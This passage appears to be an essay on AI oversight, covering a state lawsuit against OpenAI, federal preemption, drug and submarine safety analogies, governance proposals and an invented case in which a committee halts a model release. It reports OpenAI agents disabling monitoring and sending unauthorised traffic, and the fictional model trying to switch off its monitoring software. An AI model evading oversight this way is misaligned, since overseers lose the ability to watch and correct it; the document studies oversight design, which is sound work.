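The state uses some of OpenAI's research against it, including the company's report that agents working inside OpenAI had disabled monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing such findings is risky. But hiding them is also risky, because the state accuses OpenAI of doing that.

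The fines are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled customers, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants court orders, which could matter more than a fine of either size. A judge who ordered OpenAI to isolate its tests properly would be doing part of a regulator's job, but only for one company and only after the damage had happened.

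Bonta's office does well on some of the checks. Voters elect the attorney general, so the governor cannot dismiss him, and the office had already won conditions from OpenAI during the company's restructuring. But it has less technical expertise than the institutes, and a lawsuit can take years. Other states can also sue. Florida had already sued OpenAI over alleged deception about ChatGPT's dangers, including to children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

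### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws within its powers. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of losing funds can discourage a state from passing new ones.

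The later drafts offered more in return. In June 2026 a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, proposed in the House a three-year preemption of state laws on developing AI (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these bills seems to have become law by early December.

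Companies reasonably argue for preemption on the grounds that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also backed a political fund that favours a single national policy and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The FTC's opponents similarly went to Congress in 1980.

The Senate's exchange could be good for safety, since no state can block a model by itself today. But after the Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, the president can probably dismiss whoever runs a federal body with that power. A state attorney general has less formal authority but is harder for Washington to remove. It would be sensible to ask, before accepting the exchange, what happens to the states' powers if the new federal body has no staff or never uses its veto.

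### Overridden, or never given the power?

Some of these bodies never had any legal power to lose, though people often describe all these events as safety regulators losing to industry. A simple test is to look for a date on which the body could lawfully have said no, and then ask whether somebody took that power away.

The American and British institutes never had such a date. Neither did California's attorney general under the vetoed bill, because a governor's veto is part of the lawmaking process. The companies that opposed the bill used informal power, but on the lawmakers who were deciding whether to create an overseer. Bonta's actual powers, under the older laws and SB 53, are intact but would be overridden if Congress preempted them.

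The delay to Europe's high-risk AI rules is the closest case to an override. A law already in force set the date when national authorities would start applying the rules, and lawmakers postponed it five weeks before it arrived. They had every right to do so, but so did Congress in the FTC's case. The authorities will make no decisions under most of these rules until December 2027.

An institute without legal powers needs a statute that grants them, and better protection for its director would help little. National authorities in Europe already have powers by statute, so they need the new dates to stay in place.

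### The case for waiting

The best argument for Europe's delay is that the rules could not have worked in August 2026. Companies would have had to guess what the standards would require, pay to comply, and perhaps pay again when the standards arrived. The authorities weren't ready either. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, although the deadline had been the previous August. People learn to ignore a law that nobody can follow or enforce, and a new regulator then loses some of the legitimacy it will need later.

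*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay did not go far enough, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and lawmakers gained time but made mostly cosmetic changes. If that is right, the same complaints will return in 2027. They may return even if it is wrong, because companies have now seen that lawmakers can postpone a deadline.

California's narrower law is also reasonably defensible. Nobody in 2024 knew what a good audit of an advanced model looked like, and a law that makes companies publish their methods and report accidents can help people find out. The stronger bill might not have prevented the July attack. Its ban on releases concerned "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and OpenAI had not released the models it was testing. But a yearly audit might have found the weak isolation, and the audits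 look like the biggest loss among the things California gave up.

Testing institutes may learn more if they can't block a release. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent shares less with a principal who might use the information to choose something the agent dislikes. Similarly, a company may well be more open with testers who have no veto, and lend them a model without its safeguards. This is a good reason to keep testing separate from the power to stop a release. But somebody still needs that power, and in the United States nobody at the federal level seems to have it.

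## Building an overseer whose decisions hold

No US federal body can stop the release of an AI model, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a new drug off the market just by not approving it. The FDA has had this power only since 1962, when Congress changed the law after one of the agency's reviewers held back a dangerous drug under much weaker rules.

### Frances Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

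In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. The agency could extend the wait to 180 days.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She and two colleagues, a chemist and another pharmacologist, thought the evidence of safety was thin. Kelsey got more time by finding the application incomplete. An incomplete application did not count as filed, so the 60 days started again when Merrell sent more data. She wrote the first letter declaring it incomplete in November, just before the 60 days ran out. Merrell's staff contacted the FDA about fifty times and complained to her superiors, who backed her.

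In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. In May she told Merrell that the company seemed to have known about the nerve damage and kept quiet. She also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, since something that harmed adult nerves might harm a fetus too, but Merrell had no good evidence. That November a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to babies born with severely shortened limbs, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Merrell gave up its American application in March 1962. Worldwide, the drug had harmed an estimated 10,000 babies or more.

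Kelsey won by delaying. She was not looking for birth defects at first, and if German doctors had taken two more years to notice them, she might have run out of reasons to object. But her questions were good, and each extra 60 days allowed time for evidence to arrive from elsewhere.

Frances Kelsey's authority over thalidomide also had a gap, because the law hardly regulated clinical trials. Merrell gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. The FDA later counted 17 affected babies in the United States, including some whose mothers had got the drug abroad. Europe's AI Act has a similar gap for testing.

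The 1962 law required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it tightened the rules for trials. It also barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. Under the old law, a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object in time, so Kelsey could have lost by missing one deadline.

Refusing by default harms some patients. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year by more than half. That number was already falling before the law passed in 1962, so the law probably does not explain the whole drop. Still, some patients surely died waiting for drugs that would have helped them, and newspapers can't name them as they can the children thalidomide injured.

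### The Navy's separate authority for submarine safety

On April 10, 1963, the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test, killing all 129 people on board. Navy investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not then surface. By the end of the year the Navy had created SUBSAFE, a programme to make sure submarines keep water out and can recover if it gets in.

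SUBSAFE divides authority among three parties. A programme manager manages the budget and the schedule. A separate technical authority decides which designs, materials and repairs are acceptable, and the programme manager may choose among those options but cannot add one. A third group audits the work. However sure an engineer is, a critical part counts as safe only if there is a record of a measurement or test that someone else can check.

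Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people on board. The *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE certified because the Navy had postponed the full SUBSAFE work. Nobody knows for certain why it sank or whether that work would have saved it.

This is an excellent record. From the end of the Second World War to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines outside combat, or about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now. Some of the difference may be due to better technology rather than SUBSAFE, since early submarines were primitive.

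The programme also depends on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for steel castings that went into Navy submarines. No submarine sank as a result, but the auditors had relied on the foundry's figures throughout.

SUBSAFE has advantages that an AI overseer would lack. The Navy is the only customer for its submarines, so a shipyard that dislikes the rules cannot sell to someone else, and the people who approve a submarine know people who will sail in it. The programme's narrow scope also makes it hard to argue about where its authority ends. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia still thought NASA could copy the main idea. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them, get its money directly from headquarters, and have no responsibility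 for cost or schedule.

### Design choices and what they cost

Refusing by default protects an overseer that is busy, divided or short of members. It also delays good products, so it suits products whose possible harm far exceeds their benefit, as Aghion and Tirole's model also implies. Refusing by default creates some of the pressure that the other choices have to withstand.

An overseer that gets all its facts from the company needs its own access and staff. Kelsey worked with a chemist and a pharmacologist, neither of whom worked for Merrell. But good technical staff are expensive, and in AI many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would inspect. A smaller overseer can repeat a few of the company's most important tests itself, without announcing in advance which ones.

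The thrift regulator got 12 to 15 percent of its money from Washington Mutual's fees, and funding that the bank could not cut would have helped it. A compulsory levy on the whole industry works fairly well, as FASB, which sets accounting standards, found after 2002. A voluntary pool is weaker because any company can stop paying. If five AI companies paid equal shares, each would supply 20 percent of the money, a larger share than Washington Mutual's. A pool should therefore collect several years' money in advance. The drawback of a secure budget is that it gives a lazy overseer little reason to improve.

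Members who can lose their seats only for serious misconduct are harder to punish for an unwelcome decision. The charter should exempt sitting members from new eligibility rules. Otherwise the owner can use such rules to remove them, as Magnum did with the Ben & Jerry's board. Protection from dismissal also keeps bad members in place, so fixed, non-renewable terms are a sensible limit on it. The Supreme Court has probably ruled out this protection for American federal agencies that can block products.

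Triggers fixed in advance help when a decision would otherwise look like one person's opinion, and they work best when they describe something people can measure. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Applying those thresholds before a release means forecasting a disaster, and the company will have its own forecast. A model getting out of its test environment is a better trigger because people can observe whether it has happened.

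*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes two thresholds for dangerous abilities in a government-run AI project. Staff would have to report an ability that reached the first threshold, which would be set well below the second, where work must halt. This would give the overseer time to prepare. Any threshold can go out of date, and a company may train its model to score just below it.

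Publishing reasons and overruled warnings makes it harder to bury a finding like the Boeing test pilot's. But people whose names are on a decision may then choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. A review should therefore judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available, even if it turned out badly. Details that would help an attacker still have to stay secret.

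A ban can be so drastic that nobody expects an overseer to use it. Graded sanctions address this problem by letting the overseer begin with a question and move to a warning, an order and finally a halt. But companies take the early steps seriously only if they believe a halt could follow, and an overseer can spend years on those steps. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

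Allies among staff and customers matter because somebody has to carry out the decision. FASB had much the same rule in 2004 as in 1994 but far better allies. An overseer can look for allies in a quiet year by explaining its rules to engineers and by asking large customers to agree in their contracts to accept delays for safety. But allies have their own interests, and an overseer that relies on one group may start protecting that group.

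Finally, an organization needs to rehearse carrying out the overseer's order to stop. The first rehearsal may reveal that nobody has the password or that a partner company can keep selling the product. Rehearsals take working time, and some will delay a harmless release, but they also let people practice obeying the overseer when little is at stake.

### A supervisor who can stop a training run

Several 2026 proposals would give someone outside an AI company the power to stop it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

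An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested. If nobody has tested the stop, admitting that also counts. The paper warns against treating the number of stops as a score, since frequent stops may mean vigilant supervision or careless work earlier on. It suggests counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them instead.

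The paper's main proposal is to turn the evaluators whom AI companies have agreed to admit into supervisors. A pooled fund would pay them. They could take a concern to a senior manager, then to the company's board, then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step. At the end, a person who does not report to the chief executive could stop a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing
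- releasing a model above a set level of ability
- letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment

Companies would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose one model takes 120 days to build and 40 to check, and its successor takes 60 to build and 90 to check. If the company starts on a third model as soon as the second is built, and the third also takes 60 days, it will be ready a month before the check of the second is finished. The paper calls the unfinished work "review debt". It argues that a company should say in advance what it will finish checking before it takes the next step, but does not claim that checking must always be faster than building. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

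Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their arrangements for now, with contracts to follow and then laws. They support this order with a list of fifty older safeguards, from football referees to product recalls, almost all of which began as a single rule. The list is weak evidence because people remember the safeguards that lasted, and many other single rules presumably never developed into lasting safeguards. They acknowledge that a company can withdraw from a contract when a stop would be very expensive, which is when the contract matters most. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so those three could gain if companies took their advice.

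### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the law to do some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

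An overseer's power to block a release matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, while Anthropic wanted a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warned against giving regulators too broad a power. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objected to his comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to supervisors backed by serious government penalties. Karpf also doubted that the industry would ever restrain itself, and noted that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

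David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments but small ones cannot. This is capture in Stigler's sense, in which rules keep out competitors.

Sacks is right that a fixed compliance cost is a bigger burden for small companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. But a law can exempt companies that use less than a certain amount of computing, and then the makers of the many small custom models that Sacks worries about would pay nothing. The exemption has a risk, because people can download some fairly capable small models and remove their safeguards.

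Showing that Anthropic might gain from the plan also isn't enough to prove regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would need to show that the rules depart from the public interest and that Anthropic intended them to. A rule can serve the public even if a company wants it for selfish reasons. Even so, Congress shouldn't let the companies write the exemptions or choose the evaluators.

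Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their leaders want a bill, but the White House may well resist one.

### Safety committees that the law requires

Another proposal would put the overseer on the company's board. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) want state corporate law to require every AI startup to create a safety committee of three independent directors with expertise in AI safety. They model it on the audit committees of listed companies. The safety committee would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend rules for the company, and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost startups money they badly need, but think the danger justifies it.

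Requiring the committee by law has an advantage over making it voluntary, because no company would lose ground to competitors by being the only one with a committee. Expert members would also be harder to mislead than generalists. But the committee would only review and recommend, so it would have legitimacy but little else. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association keep a public list of possible members. Venture capitalists finance the startups, so it would be better for someone else to keep the list. A state that adopted the proposal could make it much stronger by adding one sentence barring companies from releasing a model above a certain level of ability without the committee's approval.

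### Guardians who answer to nobody

The more protection an overseer has, the harder it is for anyone to correct its mistakes. Fried and Reiter raise this objection to what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors to protect a social mission. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

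Fried and Reiter's argument starts with incentives. A company that wants profit can pay its managers more when profits rise, but nobody can measure a mission such as benefiting humanity well enough to tie pay to it. The guardians also don't have to please investors, who cannot replace them. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". With a vague goal, no reward for reaching it and nobody to answer to, they may follow their own enthusiasms, take enormous risks with other people's money, and misjudge how everyone else will respond.

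Guardians can hurt investors and also defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call double trouble. The Ben & Jerry's board cost Unilever a great deal, and its ice cream still ended up on sale in the West Bank indefinitely. OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out the company's investors in 2023. After Altman's return, several of the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety left and started competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result, and they conclude that such guardians can be worse than useless.

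Their remedy is to let a large enough majority of stockholders remove the guardians, a "kill switch" that Anthropic described when it set up its trust. They acknowledge that guardians whom investors can dismiss are less able to protect the public. They also advise regulators not to rely on companies to appoint guardians voluntarily, because if only one or two companies have them, the others will rush to take whatever business those companies turn down.

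People usually worry that guardians will do too little rather than too much. Guardians hear mostly from the people they oversee, the company needs money, and the staff own shares. A guardian who never objects keeps a pleasant and prestigious job. Most of the evidence on dependence supports this worry, and timid guardians attract much less attention than reckless ones. We can therefore learn little from two spectacular failures about which mistake is more common.

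Another explanation for both failures is that the guardians defeated their own mission because they lost. If Unilever had been unable to transfer the trademark rights, the Israeli licence would have expired as the board wanted. If OpenAI's staff had had nowhere to go, Altman would probably have stayed out. Fried and Reiter call these guardians fully insulated, but they were protected only from dismissal by investors and could still be bypassed. Their experience is at least as much evidence against starting a fight without the power to enforce the result as it is against independence.

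This reply does not fully answer the objection. More power would have spared those guardians the second kind of trouble, but it would also have let them do more damage if they were wrong. OpenAI's directors had not interviewed the witnesses behind their main accusations, and nobody with legal authority could have made them do so before acting.

The best solution is probably to make guardians accountable to someone other than the people they restrain. A court or a state attorney general could remove members for dishonesty or neglect, and an independent panel could hear quick appeals. Members could serve fixed terms and publish their reasons. If only investors hold the kill switch, the people who decide whether to use it lose money when the guardians do their job. Anthropic's employee vote on one director has some of the same weakness, because most employees own shares. A better switch would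 require both investors and a public official to agree.

### When pressure usefully corrects an overseer

Informal power sometimes improves a decision. By the late 1980s, thousands of Americans with AIDS were dying while the FDA insisted on its usual long trials. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters. They had no legal authority over drug approvals, but some of them had studied how trials worked and brought detailed proposals. The FDA widened access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 it adopted rules that let it approve drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, as long as companies confirmed the benefit in later trials.

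The change had drawbacks too. Some companies took years to finish those later trials, and some of the drugs turned out not to help. But on the whole the protesters were right that the agency had been weighing the danger of approving a bad drug much more heavily than the danger of waiting.

This pressure differed from the 1994 campaign against FASB. The protesters would have taken the risky drugs themselves, whereas the companies wanted to keep leaving out figures that mattered to investors. The protesters also gave the FDA information about what patients would accept. And the FDA could still refuse the next drug, while FASB gave way partly because Congress might have taken away its independence.

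An overseer under pressure can use the same differences to decide whether to listen. If its critics bring new facts, or would bear the harm themselves, it should reconsider, however hostile they are. If they bring only a threat, it should still weigh the consequences of resisting, but without taking the threat as evidence that its original decision was wrong. This is difficult in practice because most campaigns combine threats with legitimate reasons to reconsider. OpenAI's staff fairly complained that Altman's dismissal had not been explained, but they also had a financial interest in the outcome because they had shares to sell.

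### An invented example: halting a release in 72 hours

Imagine a company called Tarn plans to release a new AI model at 9 a.m. on Thursday. At 9 a.m. on Monday, its safety committee's testers report that the model tried to switch off its monitoring software in 6 of 200 test runs, or 3 percent. Tarn's written limit is 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, a set of 200 runs would include six or more attempts less than 2 percent of the time, so the result is unlikely to be bad luck. The committee's three members have 72 hours before the release.

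Its chances depend mostly on what it settled months earlier:

- A release means any access for people outside the company, including a "preview" for selected customers. Wide use inside the company counts as well.
- No release can go ahead without two of the three members' signatures. If they do nothing, the model stays where it is.
- Once a model has failed, a repaired version must complete 300 runs without a single attempt. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would manage this only about 5 percent of the time.
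- The full board can overrule the committee, but only by a recorded vote with written reasons, which go to the state attorney general.
- Two named engineers can block the release, and the company may not punish them for obeying. They practised on a minor update in the spring. It took five hours, because nobody knew whom to call at the cloud company that also sells Tarn's models. It now takes 40 minutes.
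- The committee has already paid its own lawyer and testers for the year.
- Staff bonuses do not depend on launch dates, and contracts with the largest customers allow delays for safety.
- The chief technology officer has agreed to explain any halt to the staff in person, and has seen a draft of what she would say.

On Monday morning the committee tells the engineers to block the release, and asks the cloud company to confirm in writing that it has blocked it too. The committee tells the chief executive before he hears from anyone else. By noon the testers have saved the records of all 200 runs. By evening the chief technology officer has told the staff what the testers found, what the committee doesn't know yet, and when it will decide.

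On Tuesday the committee looks for reasons it might be wrong. The engineers who built the model say the test was confusing and the model may have taken the monitor for a broken program. This is plausible, so the testers write a clearer version, run it 200 times, and see five attempts. Two members interview the engineers separately, without their managers. The third calls the biggest customers and learns that most can wait two weeks, but a hospital group needs one feature by Friday. Tarn can supply that feature with the old model.

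Tarn delivers a repaired model late on Tuesday night. Each run takes half an hour, so the committee's 20 machines can finish 300 runs in seven and a half hours. By Wednesday afternoon the model has made two attempts in 300 runs. The chief executive points out that this is 0.67 percent, below the limit, and asks for approval. The committee refuses, because a model with a true rate of 1.5 percent would do this well about one time in six. The requirement for 300 clean runs was already in writing, so the committee did not have to come up with that argument on Wednesday.

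On Wednesday evening, the committee publishes a one-page decision with the test's findings and the result that would end the halt, leaving out details that would help someone misuse the model. The launch planned for 9 a.m. on Thursday does not go ahead. If the delay costs Tarn $5 million a day and the next repair takes ten days, the halt will cost $50 million.

During those three days, members should watch for signs that the decision is slipping away from them.

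| Sign | What may be happening | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Executives start calling members one at a time | They are looking for the second signature | Take all calls together and keep notes |
| Someone proposes a "limited preview" | The release is going ahead under another name | Point to the written definition |
| The company wants to change the test after seeing the result | The limit is becoming negotiable | Run the new test as well, and keep the old result |
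| A tester moves to another project | Staff are learning that bad news is costly | Ask for the tester back the same day, in writing |
| The cloud company does not confirm the block | A partner can bypass the halt | Call its head of safety, then its lawyers |
| A rival or an investor offers jobs to the model's team | Leaving has become cheap | Tell the staff what would end the halt, and when |
| Reporters have the company's version first | The committee is losing the staff and customers | Publish its reasons early, even if they are incomplete |

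One of these signs alone may have an innocent explanation, but if three appear on the same day, the committee should stop working on the test for an hour and call the people whose cooperation it needs, starting with the two engineers and the chief technology officer.

The full board may still overrule it. In that case, members should make sure the vote and the reasons reach the attorney general before the release, and then decide whether to stay. Resigning would alert the public that something had gone wrong, but it would also leave three empty seats, and under Tarn's rules no later model could be released until at least two were filled. The board would then choose the replacements in a hurry, so members should settle beforehand who appoints their successors.
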